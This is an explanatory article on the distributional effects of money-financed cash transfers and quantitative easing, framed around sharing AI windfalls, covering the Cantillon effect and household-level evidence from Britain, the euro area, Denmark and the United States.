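# Who receives the gains when AI windfalls are distributed through money creation and cash payments

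## How new money reaches people and what counts as a gain

AI can shift income from workers to the owners of assets such as AI company shares, chips, power plants and well-placed land. An AI windfall is the unusually large income or wealth that these owners collect. A government that wants everyone to have some of it can send out money, most simply in equal payments. Suppose AI has cut wages and the government sends every adult the same cheque. Who is richer a few years later?

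On the day the cheques arrive, everyone is richer by the same amount, and the poor gain most relative to what they had. Then people spend the money, and it passes to landlords, supermarkets and eventually the supermarkets' shareholders. Rents and share prices may move. Somebody also has to cover the cost, and it matters whether that is a taxpayer, a buyer of government bonds, or a central bank (the public institution that issues a country's money, such as the US Federal Reserve). Economists have studied all of these steps, mostly in episodes unrelated to AI, such as central banks' bond purchases after 2008 and the American pandemic payments. Following their work takes some bookkeeping and a definition of "richer".

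### Where the money comes from

Most of the money people use is bank deposits, and commercial banks create deposits by lending. If a couple borrows $300,000 to buy a house, the bank records a $300,000 loan as an asset and a $300,000 deposit as a liability. It does not take the money from another customer's account. The couple receive the new money first, but they hold it only briefly before paying the seller. Borrowing does not make them richer, because the debt equals the deposit. As they repay the loan, the deposits they use to repay it disappear.

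Commercial banks pay one another in a different kind of money, called reserves, which they hold as balances at the central bank. Only the central bank can create reserves, and it now usually pays interest on them. Households cannot hold reserves.

Quantitative easing (QE) is a central bank's purchase of bonds or other assets with newly created reserves. Central banks took it up in earnest when short-term interest rates were already near zero and they wanted longer-term rates to fall too. Suppose a central bank buys a $100 government bond from a pension fund. The fund has no account at the central bank, so its own bank stands in between, and three balance sheets change:

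| | Assets | Liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | bond −$100, deposit +$100 | no change |
| The fund's bank | reserves +$100 | deposit owed to the fund +$100 |
| Central bank | bond +$100 | reserves owed to the bank +$100 |

The pension fund receives the $100 of new money first, but it is no richer because it gave up a bond worth the same amount. (If a commercial bank sells a bond it holds, it receives reserves and no new deposit is created.) The government still owes the same debt, now to the central bank. Together, the government and central bank have replaced a long-term, fixed-rate debt with an overnight, variable-rate debt to banks, which is cheap while rates are low and expensive once they rise.

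A cheque works differently, because the household gives up nothing to get it. The accounting for a $1,000 cheque depends on who finances it. In a debt-financed transfer, the government sells a bond to the public, in this example to the same pension fund. In a money-financed transfer, the central bank creates the money.

| | Debt-financed cheque | Money-financed cheque |
|---|---|---|
| Household | deposit +$1,000 | deposit +$1,000 |
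| Pension fund | deposit −$1,000, bond +$1,000 | no change |
| Commercial banks | no change overall | reserves +$1,000, deposits owed +$1,000 |
| Central bank | no change overall | claim on the government +$1,000, reserves owed +$1,000 |
| Government | bond owed +$1,000 | debt to the central bank +$1,000 |

Either way the household is the first recipient and is $1,000 richer, and the government is $1,000 poorer. The debt-financed cheque leaves the total of bank deposits where it was, because the pension fund's balance falls by as much as the household's rises. The money-financed cheque adds a new deposit. (With a tax-financed cheque, a taxpayer's deposit falls and nobody owes anything afterwards.)

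If the government sells the bond to the pension fund, and the central bank then buys it from the fund through QE, the two operations together amount to the money-financed cheque. The United States did something close to this in 2020 and 2021, when the Treasury borrowed to pay for the pandemic cheques while the Federal Reserve was buying Treasury bonds on a huge scale. The main difference from a true money-financed transfer is that people may expect the central bank to reverse its purchases one day.

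### Cantillon's miners

The Cantillon effect is the gain that early recipients of new money make at the expense of late ones. Richard Cantillon, an Irish-born banker who worked in Paris, described it in his *Essai sur la nature du commerce en général*, published in 1755, some twenty years after his death. He imagined a country that opens a gold or silver mine. The mine's owners, smelters and refiners get the metal first and spend more on meat, wine and clothes. The prices of those goods rise, and the farmers and merchants who sell them gain next. People on fixed incomes, such as servants, labourers on set wages and landowners whose leases still have years to run, pay the higher prices before any of the new metal reaches them, and have to consume less.

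When a pension fund sells a bond to the central bank under QE, the deposit it receives makes it no richer, because it has given up a bond worth exactly as much. Cantillon's miners, by contrast, were richer as soon as the metal came out of the ground. Critics of QE often miss this difference when they borrow his argument and say that central banks hand new money to financiers, while everyone else gets it last, after prices have gone up. Under QE, any gain has to come through prices. When a very large buyer enters the bond market, bond prices rise, and everyone who holds similar bonds gains wealth, including people who never sell to the central bank or receive any of the new money. An announcement can be enough to raise prices before the central bank has created any money. Who gains from QE therefore depends much more on who owned the assets beforehand than on who got the money first.

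The original claim is partly right. People who can borrow early and cheaply may buy houses or shares before prices finish rising, and access to credit is very unequal. But their gain still depends on prices rising and on having collateral to borrow against.

Cantillon's reasoning fits cheques better, since recipients get money without giving anything up, and an adult left off the list faces any price rises that follow. But if everyone gets the same amount on the same day, nobody gets the new money first, and gains start to differ only when people spend it. Cantillon also argued that new money pushes interest rates down when it reaches lenders and up when it reaches spenders, because their spending gives businesses a reason to borrow. That is a fair first guess at how the effects of QE and cheques differ.

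### From new money to a household's budget

Apart from the cheque itself, new money reaches households by four main channels.

The first channel is jobs and wages. When people spend more, or when cheaper credit leads firms to invest, firms hire. Someone who would otherwise have been out of work gains an entire wage, and much of this gain goes to low earners because they tend to lose their jobs first in a slump. The channel might be weaker in the situation that would prompt an AI cheque. If firms meet extra demand by renting more computing power instead of hiring, the new spending goes to the owners of data centres.

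Interest is the second channel. Lower rates reduce income for people with savings accounts and help people with variable-rate loans. Fixed-rate borrowers benefit only if they can refinance. After QE, the central bank also pays commercial banks interest on their reserves, and the banks decide how much of it to pass on to depositors.

Asset prices move because a given stream of income is worth more when interest rates are lower. Take an asset that pays $4 a year for ever. Its price is the payment divided by the rate of return that buyers demand:

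$$P = \frac{4}{r}$$

An asset that pays $4 a year forever costs $100 when the interest rate $r$ is 4%, and $133 when it is 3%. If the rate falls from 4% to 3%, the owner is a third wealthier but still receives $4 a year. She can consume more than she had planned if she sells, but if she meant to keep the asset for life, her consumption need not change. A young person saving up to buy the same asset is worse off. A wealth gain (a rise in the market value of what someone owns) can therefore come without a welfare gain (a rise in what that person can consume over a lifetime). Economists have measured this difference using Norwegian household records.

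The last channel is inflation, which reduces the real value of any sum fixed in money. If prices rise 10% more than expected, the real value of a $200,000 fixed-rate mortgage falls by about $18,000, and that of a $20,000 savings account falls by about $1,800. Middle-aged homeowners with large fixed-rate mortgages usually gain, provided their wages keep up. Retired people living off deposits lose, as do tenants with some cash and no mortgage.

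An equal cheque can set off all four, but at different speeds. Share prices can move within minutes of an announcement, while rents change when leases come up for renewal.

### Four ways to gain, and two households

People arguing over who "gets" the money from a policy often mean different things. They may mean the people who receive the cash first, those who hold it later, those whose assets rose in price, or those who consume more than before, for example by eating better food, having a tooth repaired or working fewer hours.

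Two households are enough to pull these apart. One rents a flat. The other owns that flat and also runs a small garage, where the owner does all the work. The government sends each household $3,000 a year, with newly created money. The landlord knows that the tenant can now pay more and adds $1,000 a year to the rent. The tenant spends the remaining $2,000 on overdue repairs to an old car, at the landlord's garage. The landlord saves everything. Buyers of flats expect the higher rent to last and want a 5% return, so the extra $1,000 a year adds $20,000 to the price of the flat. After three years:

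| | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the government | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Still in the bank | $0 | $18,000 |
| Rise in the value of assets | $0 | $20,000 |
| Extra consumption | $6,000 | $0 |

The two households gain equally by the first measure. The landlord has the whole gain by the second and third, so it would be true to say that all the money ended up with a property owner. Only the tenant has gained so far by the fourth measure, though this makes the policy look slightly better than it is, because the landlord will eventually spend the $18,000 too.

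The drift of transferred money to rich savers across a whole economy is called trickling up. It is easy to confuse with leakage, the part of a payment meant for households in general that ends up as higher wealth or income for owners of assets. In the example, only the extra rent is leakage, because the tenant pays $1,000 of the $3,000 for the same flat as before. The landlord earned the other $2,000 by fixing the tenant's car. Counting all $3,000 as the tenant's loss because it reached the landlord would overstate that loss threefold.

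How the government finances the cheques also changes the table. Suppose it raises the $6,000 a year by taxing the landlord. Each year the landlord pays $6,000 and gets back a $3,000 cheque, $1,000 of extra rent and $2,000 from the garage. The landlord's bank balance doesn't change, and the same money can circulate indefinitely. The tenant consumes exactly what they did before, and the flat is still worth $20,000 more.

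### Who owns what in the United States

So the result depends heavily on who already owns the flats and shares. The best regular source for the United States is the Federal Reserve, whose *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly figures for household wealth since 1989, grouped by how much households own. Its staff build these figures from the national balance sheet and a detailed survey of families that runs only every three years, so they are partly estimated.

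Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of all net worth (what people own minus what they owe), the highest share on record. The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%.

Shares are even more concentrated. According to IBTimes' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026), the top 1% held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the same quarter, and the bottom half held 0.6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026) puts the top 1%'s holdings at $32.9 trillion and the bottom half's at $374 billion. This category includes shares in private companies, which founders and family owners hold in large amounts, but excludes shares held through workplace retirement accounts, which are more widely spread.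 FRED's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts the top 1%'s share of all financial assets, a wider category that includes deposits and pensions, at 36.5%, up from 35.1% a year earlier.

A cheque of $1,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $270 billion. A 1% rise in share prices adds about $329 billion to the holdings of the top 1% and less than $4 billion to those of the bottom half. If the cheques raised share prices by 1%, the richest households would make a paper gain larger than the cost of the programme, even though they received only their own cheques from it. Whether cheques do raise share prices is an empirical question, and such a gain takes no money from poorer recipients. But it shows how a study of wealth and a study of consumption can reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

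Housing wealth is spread more widely than share wealth. Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026) puts the real estate of the top 0.1% at nearly $2 trillion and that of the rest of the top 1% at $4.7 trillion, together about a fifth of what the top 1% holds in shares. The bottom half's wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes, and a mortgage magnifies the effect of price changes in both directions. Beren notes that the bottom half's share of national wealth peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash. Rising house prices therefore help many people of modest means who own homes, while tenants face higher rents. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 family survey, homeowners are worth $458,900 and renters $10,600 (FitzGerald, *Homeowners Are Worth $458,900. Renters Are Worth $10,600*, 2026).

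A general rise in prices also moves purchasing power from the young to the old, even when nobody's income changes, because older people are more often in a position to sell assets and younger people still have to buy them. Young adults hold 2% of the nation's wealth and seniors hold 46%, according to *Young Adults Hold a Shrinking Share of the Nation's Wealth* (Walsh, 2026).

The same 2025 survey shows how much the choice of measure matters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), median family income rose 7% after inflation between 2022 and 2025, while average income fell 6% because of declines at the top, and income inequality fell slightly. Over the same three years, the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31%, to $3.6 million, Rugaber reports in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*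 (2026).

Much of that increase came from the stock market, and much of the market's rise came from AI. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, household wealth grew by a record $12.8 trillion, of which $10.7 trillion came from shares, according to Megaw's *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026). So far, the AI windfall has reached American households largely as higher share prices. It is harder to establish exactly which households own the AI companies. The economist Eric Zwick pointed out to Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve's method assumes every wealth group holds the same mix of stocks, so the data cannot be used to tell whether the very richest hold more AI shares than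 other rich households. The groups' membership also changes from quarter to quarter, and some people are in today's top 0.1% because a company they own or work for took off.

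## Britain's quantitative easing, 2008 to 2014

During the financial crisis, the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, cut Bank Rate, the short-term interest rate it controls, from 5.5% at the end of 2007 to 0.5% in March 2009. That left little to cut, so it began quantitative easing (QE) the same month. It bought £200 billion of assets by January 2010 and another £125 billion between October 2011 and May 2012. In July 2012 it voted for a further £50 billion, bringing the total to £375 billion. Almost all of the money went on gilts, which are British government bonds.

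The Bank expected the first recipients, pension funds and other investors, to spend their new deposits on shares and corporate bonds. The sellers would then have deposits to invest. These trades only moved deposits from one holder to another, but each round of buying pushed up the prices of the assets bought.

### Who held the assets

In 2012 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Bank to explain its policies to the groups that seemed to have suffered most from them. The reply, the Bank of England's *The Distributional Effects of Asset Purchases* (2012), put the increase in household wealth from the first £325 billion of purchases at just over £600 billion, or about £10,000 per person if everyone had owned the same amount. Ownership was nothing like that equal. In a 2011 survey the top 5% of households held about 40% of all financial assets outside pensions, an average of £175,000 each.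 The median household held £1,500. (It is tempting to multiply the two figures and award the top 5% some £240 billion, but the £600 billion includes pension wealth and the 40% leaves it out.)

The Bank attributed most of the interest that savers had lost to its rate cuts rather than to QE, because most deposits pay interest that follows short-term rates, while QE worked mainly through longer-term rates and asset prices. Between September 2008 and April 2012, households received about £70 billion less interest on deposits than they would have at the old rates, and paid about £100 billion less on loans. The Bank also argued that many more people would have lost their jobs without QE, but it did not work out which households would have been affected.

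### Britain without the easing

Three of the Bank's economists, Bunn, Pugh and Yeates (2018), later tried to add up all the effects, household by household, in *The distributional impact of monetary policy easing in the UK between 2008 and 2014*. Their headline results are for the rate cuts and QE combined, not for QE alone.

The counterfactual comes from a simulation on the Bank of England's main forecasting model. In it, Bank Rate stays at 5.5% from the end of 2007, the Bank buys no bonds, and the model's households and firms expect a rate cut every quarter that doesn't happen. GDP is up to 8% lower than it actually was, and the unemployment rate 4 percentage points higher.

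The forecasting model does not produce share or house prices, so the study estimated those separately. For shares, it started from an earlier Bank estimate that the first £200 billion of QE had raised prices by about 20%, let that effect fade over time, and added the effect of lower Bank Rate. For houses, it used a small model in which prices depend on incomes, wealth, housing supply and interest rates. The study found that without the easing, real share prices in 2014 would have been 25% lower and real house prices about 20% lower. Real share prices were already 10% below their 2007 level and real house prices 15% below, so without the easing both would have been down by about a third. The gains in this study are therefore mostly losses that owners avoided.

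The share price estimate may count part of QE's effect twice, since some of the fall in long-term interest rates appears in both steps. The authors deliberately left this in because they suspected that QE had little effect on inequality, and a larger estimated rise in share prices made that conclusion harder to reach.

The authors then applied these numbers to just under 10,000 households that had taken part in all four rounds of the Wealth and Assets Survey between mid-2006 and mid-2014. Britain's statistics office runs the survey, which returns to the same households every two years. To estimate the effect on interest, the authors multiplied each household's debts and deposits by the change in average rates. They marked down the value of homes and of directly held shares and gilts by the estimated price effects. They also adjusted debts and deposits for inflation, which the easing had raised.

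Estimating the effect on jobs required more assumptions. The researchers picked workers from the survey at random to be unemployed, weighting the draw by who tends to lose work in a recession. A person aged 16 to 24 with no qualifications was about four times as likely to be picked as the average worker, and a graduate over 55 was half as likely. In the counterfactual, those picked received unemployment benefit instead of a wage, and all other workers took a pay cut.

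The study's treatment of pensions is its crudest part. For schemes that promise a fixed income, it valued that income at 2006–08 annuity rates (the price of buying a guaranteed income for life) and again at the later rates, then attributed the whole difference to monetary policy. But rising life expectancy also changes annuity rates, and the Bank had said in its 2012 report that its policy could not explain all of the fall in gilt yields.

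### Pounds and per cent

By 2012–14 the easing had added about £3,000 to the average wealth of the poorest tenth of households by wealth, and about £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. In percentage terms, the bottom half gained more than the top. The Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.612 with the easing and an estimated 0.630 without it, so on this measure the easing made wealth slightly more equal. The Gini for income barely changed (0.360 against 0.362).

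The small change in the wealth figure hides larger effects that partly cancel:

| What the easing changed | Effect on the wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| House prices | −0.013 |
| Inflation, which shrinks debts and deposits | −0.008 |
| Pension values | +0.007 |
| Share and gilt prices | +0.001 |
| Everything together | −0.017 |

The separate effects need not sum to the total. Higher house prices lower the Gini coefficient because a home is the main asset of families in the middle, while the rich also own many other assets. Share ownership is very concentrated, but directly held shares make up only 6% of household wealth, too little to change the Gini coefficient much.

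The Gini can fall while the rich gain over a hundred times as much because it measures relative differences. If everyone's wealth grows by the same percentage $g$, a household with wealth $w_i$ gains $g \times w_i$, and its share of the total gain is

$$\frac{g\,w_i}{g\,W} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

where $W$ is the wealth of the whole country. Each household's share of the gains equals its share of existing wealth, and the Gini stays exactly where it was. Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, in *How does monetary policy affect the distribution of income and wealth?*, a summary for the Bank's staff blog, illustrate this with a 10% rise for everybody. It is worth £200 to the poorest tenth of households and £195,000 to the richest tenth. The rich household is 975 times as wealthy as the poor one before the rise and 975 times as wealthy after it, but the gap between them has grown by £194,800.

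The richest tenth of households owned just over half of Britain's wealth before the crisis, so a policy that raised all wealth by the same percentage would have given them just over half of the gains. An equal payment to every household would give them a tenth. Percentage gains show whether the rich pulled further ahead in relative terms, but gains in pounds better show who can now buy more, because a week's food costs rich and poor households about the same.

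### Young and old

The effects of easing varied more by age than by income. In households headed by someone under 40, easing raised income by about 10% a year on average, because it protected jobs and reduced interest payments on debt. It lowered income by about 3% a year in households headed by someone over 65, mostly by reducing interest on savings. Wealth gains were largest for people close to retirement, who had valuable homes and large pensions they had barely begun to draw. Even with easing, the real incomes of the young fell over the period, while those of the over-65s rose.

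The paper also counts losers, meaning households that the easing left at least £500 worse off. About a third of households lost if only interest is counted. The share falls to 24% after adding jobs, wages and directly held shares and gilts, and to 4% after also adding homes and pensions. The households most likely to lose had nobody in work, rented their homes, and kept sizeable savings in the bank and little anywhere else.

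Most people did not see it this way. A 2017 survey of 6,000 households for the Bank found that a third thought they had lost from low interest rates and 13% thought they had gained. About 80% of those who felt any effect mentioned interest, and no more than 10% mentioned jobs or wages. They may have overlooked a real benefit, as Bunn and colleagues believe, but they also had some reason to be sceptical of that 4%.

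### Gains that are hard to spend

The fall from 24% to 4% comes entirely from homes and pensions. When interest rates fall, a pension fund needs a larger sum to provide a guaranteed £10,000 a year, so a retired engineer with such a pension counts as wealthier in the survey even though their income is the same.

The Bank of England estimated QE's effect on a hypothetical pension scheme that owed £100 million and had assets of £70 million in 2007. By May 2012 the scheme's shortfall had grown by £35.5 million, of which the Bank attributed £12.6 million to QE. The Bank expected employers and future employees to bear such costs. The household survey counts older workers' pensions as a gain but does not record younger workers' share of the cost.

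Higher house prices also hurt anyone who still has to buy. When Bunn and colleagues included the higher future cost of housing, it cancelled much of the overall gain from house prices and left younger households significantly worse off on housing. They regard their estimate of this cost as closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes that prices stay higher permanently and that nobody inherits anything.

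According to the Intergenerational Foundation's *What impact has monetary policy had on intergenerational fairness?* (2018), households headed by people in their early sixties had six times as much property wealth before the recession as those headed by people in their early thirties, and 16 times as much by 2014–16. Quantitative easing can account for only part of that increase, because young people's incomes also fell and fewer of them could buy a home at any price.

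### Positive Money's comparison

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in December 2016 that the poorest fifth of households had seen the largest proportional rise in net wealth since 2006. Positive Money (2017), a group that campaigns for monetary reform, replied that, in the same survey, the poorest fifth had gained £1,659 on average between 2006–08 and 2012–14, while the richest fifth had gained £314,413, or 189 times as much.

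Both figures compare wealth before and after, so they don't separate the effect of the Bank's actions from everything else that happened in those years, such as the crash, saving out of income and the repayment of debts. The average net wealth of the poorest fifth also started at minus £3,896, so Carney's percentage is a rise from a negative number and means very little. Positive Money then estimated that QE had made each household in the top 1% about £590,000 richer in financial wealth. It scaled up the Bank's £600 billion to cover later purchases and gave the top 1% a fifth of the total. If the top 1% is instead given 13%, its share of wealth in the household survey, the same arithmetic gives about £380,000.

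Bunn and colleagues' better method isolates the effect of policy, but it does not answer the main criticism of the Bank. Positive Money's *Bank of England Working Paper Considers Monetary Policy’s Effect on Inequality* (2018) pointed out that the estimated gain of £350,000 is still over 116 times the gain of £3,000.

Positive Money also objected to the counterfactual, in which the central bank does nothing for seven years in response to the worst recession since the Second World War. The paper calls this scenario illustrative. It notes that a real central bank that behaved this way would have lost its credibility, and that people would then have stopped acting as the model assumes, perhaps making things worse still. The exercise can show that most households did better than they would have with no easing, but not that they did better than they would have under some other form of help.

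Positive Money's alternative was "QE for people", a money-financed transfer. The £375 billion would have come to about £6,000 per person, but that comparison is too favourable to the transfer, because the Bank could later sell the bonds it had bought. A much smaller cheque might have raised output as much. The Bank estimated in 2012 that the first £325 billion of QE raised output by £500 to £800 per person at the peak of its effect. Ignoring further rounds of spending, a cheque of £1,000 to £1,600 each would have matched that if people spent half of it. A couple would have received £2,000 to £3,200, which is about what the whole easing added to the wealth of the poorest tenth of households and less than 1% of what it added for the richest tenth. These numbers are very rough, but the ranking of who gained most would have to change a great deal for QE to look like the more equal choice.

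### A different method

Mumtaz and Theophilopoulou (2017), in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Inequality in the UK*, used national measures of inequality rather than individual balance sheets. They calculated Gini coefficients for British wages, incomes and spending in every quarter from 1969 to 2012, using a survey of about 7,000 households a year. They put these into a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables. Unexpected interest rate rises made Britain less equal, largely because low earners lost income. That fits Bunn and colleagues' finding that easier money protected jobs.

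For QE they found the opposite effect. They assumed that QE had lowered ten-year interest rates by one percentage point, and compared forecasts for 2009 and 2010 with and without that fall. Every income group was better off with QE from late 2009, but the top group gained most and the bottom group least. With QE, spending on everyday items such as food, clothes and transport was consistently higher for the upper three of the five groups. This is the most direct British evidence on who consumed more, but it is weak because the range of possible outcomes around the forecasts was extremely wide, and a second method supported the result for incomes and everyday spending but not for wages or total spending. They call their conclusion tentative.

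The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bunn and colleagues estimated that Bank Rate accounted for most of the boost to output, so the small overall effect they found on income inequality could combine a rate cut that narrowed the gap with bond purchases that widened it. When they separated the two policies, they found that Bank Rate worked more through house prices and interest payments, and QE more through share and bond prices, but they estimated that each had only a small effect on the Gini coefficient.

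The studies seem to disagree most about wealth. Mumtaz and Theophilopoulou (2019), in *Monetary Policy and Wealth Inequality over the Great Recession in the UK*, used the same household survey as Bunn and colleagues and found that easing *raised* wealth inequality. They sorted the interviews by month and identified policy surprises from movements in interest-rate futures around the Bank's announcements. They measured inequality by dividing the wealth of the household at the 80th percentile by that of the household at the 20th. After a surprise easing, this ratio rose for about a year, mainly because households in the middle gained wealth relative to those at the bottom. Excluding housing roughly halved the effect.

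Both studies found that higher house prices raised the wealth of households in the middle. This narrows their gap with the top, which lowers the Gini coefficient, but widens their gap with people who own no home, which raises the ratio of the 80th percentile to the 20th. The ratio better reflects the position of renters with few savings. Evgenidis and Fasianos, in *Unconventional Monetary Policy and Wealth Inequalities in Great Britain*, also concluded that the effects on asset and house prices widened the wealth gap by more than inflation and lower interest payments narrowed it.

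In 2021 a House of Lords committee concluded from this evidence that QE had probably worsened wealth inequality, according to the House of Lords Library (2021). The committee thought that only taxes and public spending could offset the effect. The Bank replied that the Gini coefficient for wealth had barely changed in a decade. But the Gini coefficient would also barely change if the richest tenth received half of all the gains, because they already held roughly half of all wealth.

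## Why studies of the euro area, Denmark and the United States disagree

British researchers reached opposite conclusions about wealth from the same household survey, and findings elsewhere differ even more. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that quantitative easing (QE) made incomes in the euro area slightly more equal. Economists using Danish tax records found that lower interest rates made incomes clearly less equal. In the United States, the effect seems to depend on which tool the central bank uses and how many years later researchers measure it. Most of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things, but some of the disagreement is real.

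### Jobs in the euro area

The ECB launched its main bond-buying programme in January 2015 because it feared a long period of very low inflation. Lenza and Slacalek (2018), in *How Does Monetary Policy Affect Income and Wealth Inequality*, estimated who gained from it, first for whole countries and then for individual households.

The first step uses a vector autoregression, the kind of model that Mumtaz and Theophilopoulou applied to Britain. It uses quarterly figures from 1999 to 2016 for output, prices, unemployment, wages and house prices in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, plus long-term interest rates and share prices for the euro area. The hard part is isolating the movements in long-term rates that the ECB's purchases caused. To do this, Lenza and Slacalek looked at how market interest rates moved during the ECB's press conferences. News about short-term rates also moves markets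 on those days, so they used only the part of the movement that such news cannot explain and that hardly existed before the 2008 crisis. They then estimated the effects of a surprise of this kind that lowered long-term rates by 0.3 percentage points relative to short-term rates, a fall close to the lowest estimate of the first announcement's effect alone.

The second step spreads the national effects over households in a large European survey of income and wealth. If unemployment falls in Italy, for example, this step has to determine which unemployed Italians in the survey found work. In their 2019 version, Lenza and Slacalek estimated each person's chance of having a job from their sex, education, age, marital status and number of children, and combined it with a random draw. They moved the people with the best results into work until the fall in unemployment matched the first step, then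 repeated the exercise 200 times. Each newly employed person swapped unemployment benefit for the wage of someone with similar characteristics. For wealth, they multiplied the value of each household's homes, shares, private businesses and bonds by the estimated change in prices.

In the 2022 revision, unemployment in the lowest-income fifth of households was more than 1 percentage point lower a year after the surprise, and average income was almost 1% higher. Nearly all of the gain came from people finding work, since the pay of people who already had jobs barely changed. The poorest fifth gained most because it included most of the unemployed, even though an unemployed person from a poor household is less likely to find a job than an unemployed graduate.

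These estimates have shrunk considerably over time. In a 2019 summary for the ECB, *Quantitative easing did not increase inequality in the euro area*, Lenza and Slacalek estimated that unemployment fell by more than 2 percentage points among the poorest fifth and that their income rose by about 3%. In the other four groups, unemployment fell by less than half a point and incomes rose by about 0.5%. The ranking of the groups seems more reliable than the size of any one effect.

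The income Gini coefficient fell from 0.4314 to 0.4307. Taxes and benefits lower the euro area's income Gini by about 0.15, roughly 200 times as much. The whole bond-buying programme was larger than the surprise in the study, but far less than 200 times larger.

The Gini for wealth moved even less, from 0.6917 to 0.6915, because two effects nearly cancelled out. Higher share prices widened the gap because the rich own most of the shares, but shares are less than 5% of European households' assets. Higher house prices narrowed the gap because about 60% of households own their home, and homes are a larger part of total assets for people in the middle and below. In the 2019 estimates, median wealth rose by around 1% in each of the top four wealth groups, and equal percentage gains do not change the Gini.

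Lenza and Slacalek's baseline calculation holds dividends, interest and rents fixed, which leaves out an obvious gain for the rich. When they let financial income rise by 5%, in line with company profits, and then by as much as 20% in Italy, the income Gini hardly changed, because few European households get much of their income from financial assets. The version they published in 2024 adds a measure of company profits to the first step (Lenza and Slacalek).

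### Denmark's imported interest rates

Central banks usually cut interest rates when the economy is weak, which is also when poor people lose their jobs. If we simply compared years of high and low rates, we would therefore attribute the damage from recessions to rate cuts. *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by studying Denmark, which does not choose its own interest rate.

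Since 1987 Denmark has kept the krone at an almost constant value, first against the German mark and then against the euro. Investors can move money freely across the border, so if Danish rates fell below those set in Frankfurt, they would sell kroner and the currency would lose value. Denmark's central bank therefore usually copies Frankfurt's rate changes in full on the same day, whatever is happening in the Danish economy. Danish growth is only loosely correlated with growth in Germany and the euro area (about 0.3, lower than with the United States), so Danes have often received rate cuts meant for other economies.

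Some shocks hit both economies at once, so the researchers controlled for growth and inflation in Germany and the euro area, including forecasts, and used only the part of each rate change that these could not explain. Even the largest cut, in 2009, counts as a slight tightening, because the economy was so weak that a larger cut would have been normal.

The outcomes come from tax records for the entire adult population from 1987 to 2014. Employers and banks report most of the figures, so people have little chance to hide income. The researchers ranked households by their income over the previous three years, compared with other households of the same age. This stops pensioners from filling up the bottom groups. They then estimated what had changed two years after a cut of one percentage point:

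| Change, as % of a year's disposable income | Lowest incomes | Middle | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | about 0 | 0.5 to 1 | about 0.5 |
| Income from own business | very small | 0.1 to 0.2 | more than 1 |
| Dividends, share gains and interest received | below 0 | below 0 | about 1 |
| Saving on interest payments | under 0.5 | about 0.75 | more than 3 |
| Disposable income, after tax and benefits | about 0 | about 1 | more than 4 |
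| Value of homes and shares | about 15 | about 20 | about 60 |

Wage gains were largest around the 25th percentile, which fits the European finding about jobs. But the very lowest group got no wage gains, because few people in it work at any point in the business cycle. For the lowest-income fifth of Danes, benefits minus taxes make up 58% of disposable income.

The largest gain for the top 1% came from lower interest on their debt. They owe more than three times their annual disposable income, compared with about one and a half times for the bottom fifth, and their interest costs fell by more for each krone they owed. Banks, insurers, pension funds and foreign investors hold most Danish mortgage bonds, so they received less interest, and some of that loss may eventually reduce ordinary Danes' pensions.

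The top 1% have over four times the disposable income of the middle group, so their 4% rise was worth about 17 times as many kroner as the middle group's 1%. A one-percentage-point interest rate cut raised the top 1%'s share of all disposable income by about 3%, for example from 10% to 10.3%, and lowered the bottom group's share by almost 1.5%.

The tax records do not show what people bought, so the researchers counted new cars. Compared with the middle, the top 1% bought about 0.002 more cars per person, or 3% more than they would normally buy. That is some evidence that the rich consumed more, but new cars are a weak measure of consumption by the poor, only 1% of whom buy one in a given year. Someone on a low income is more likely to spend extra money on a used car or dental care, and neither would appear in the data.

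As in the euro area, the published Danish estimates are smaller than the early ones. *Softer monetary policy increases inequality* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2021), an early summary of the work, reported an income gain of around 1.5% in the middle of the income distribution and over 5% at the top. The pattern held in many other checks, including one that reweighted the sample so that Danish households had the same debts as American or euro-area ones.

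### American rate cuts and bond purchases

Franconi and Rella (2025), in *Monetary policy and the wealth distribution*, compared the two policies directly, using the Federal Reserve's quarterly figures on who owns American wealth. Like the ECB economists, they identified policy surprises from market movements around announcements. To make the two policies comparable, they scaled each surprise to raise GDP by 1% after three quarters, which takes either a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in the one-year interest rate or purchases that bring ten-year rates about 0.3 points closer to three-month rates.

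In an earlier version of the paper, Franconi and Rella reported that a rate cut immediately raised the net wealth of the bottom half of households by 4.6%, of the next 40% by 2.9%, and of the top 1% (excluding the top 0.1%) by 2.3%. The top 1%'s share of wealth fell at first. Six years later, the bottom half had 13% less wealth than it would have had without the cut, and only the top tenth still had more, so the top 1%'s share had risen.

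Bond purchases raised the top 1%'s share of wealth immediately, but the effect faded within a few years. The bottom half had the largest percentage gain, at 7.4%, but this added less than 0.2% to national wealth because the bottom half held only about 2.3% of all wealth in the period studied, as it does today. A 1% gain for the top 1%, who now own about a third of all wealth, would add almost twice as much.

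The wealth of the bottom half swings so widely because these households have a lot of debt relative to their assets. They owe about 73 cents for every dollar of assets, and about half of their assets are real estate. A 1% rise in house prices therefore increases their net wealth by nearly 2%, while it increases the net wealth of the top 0.1% by less than 0.1%.

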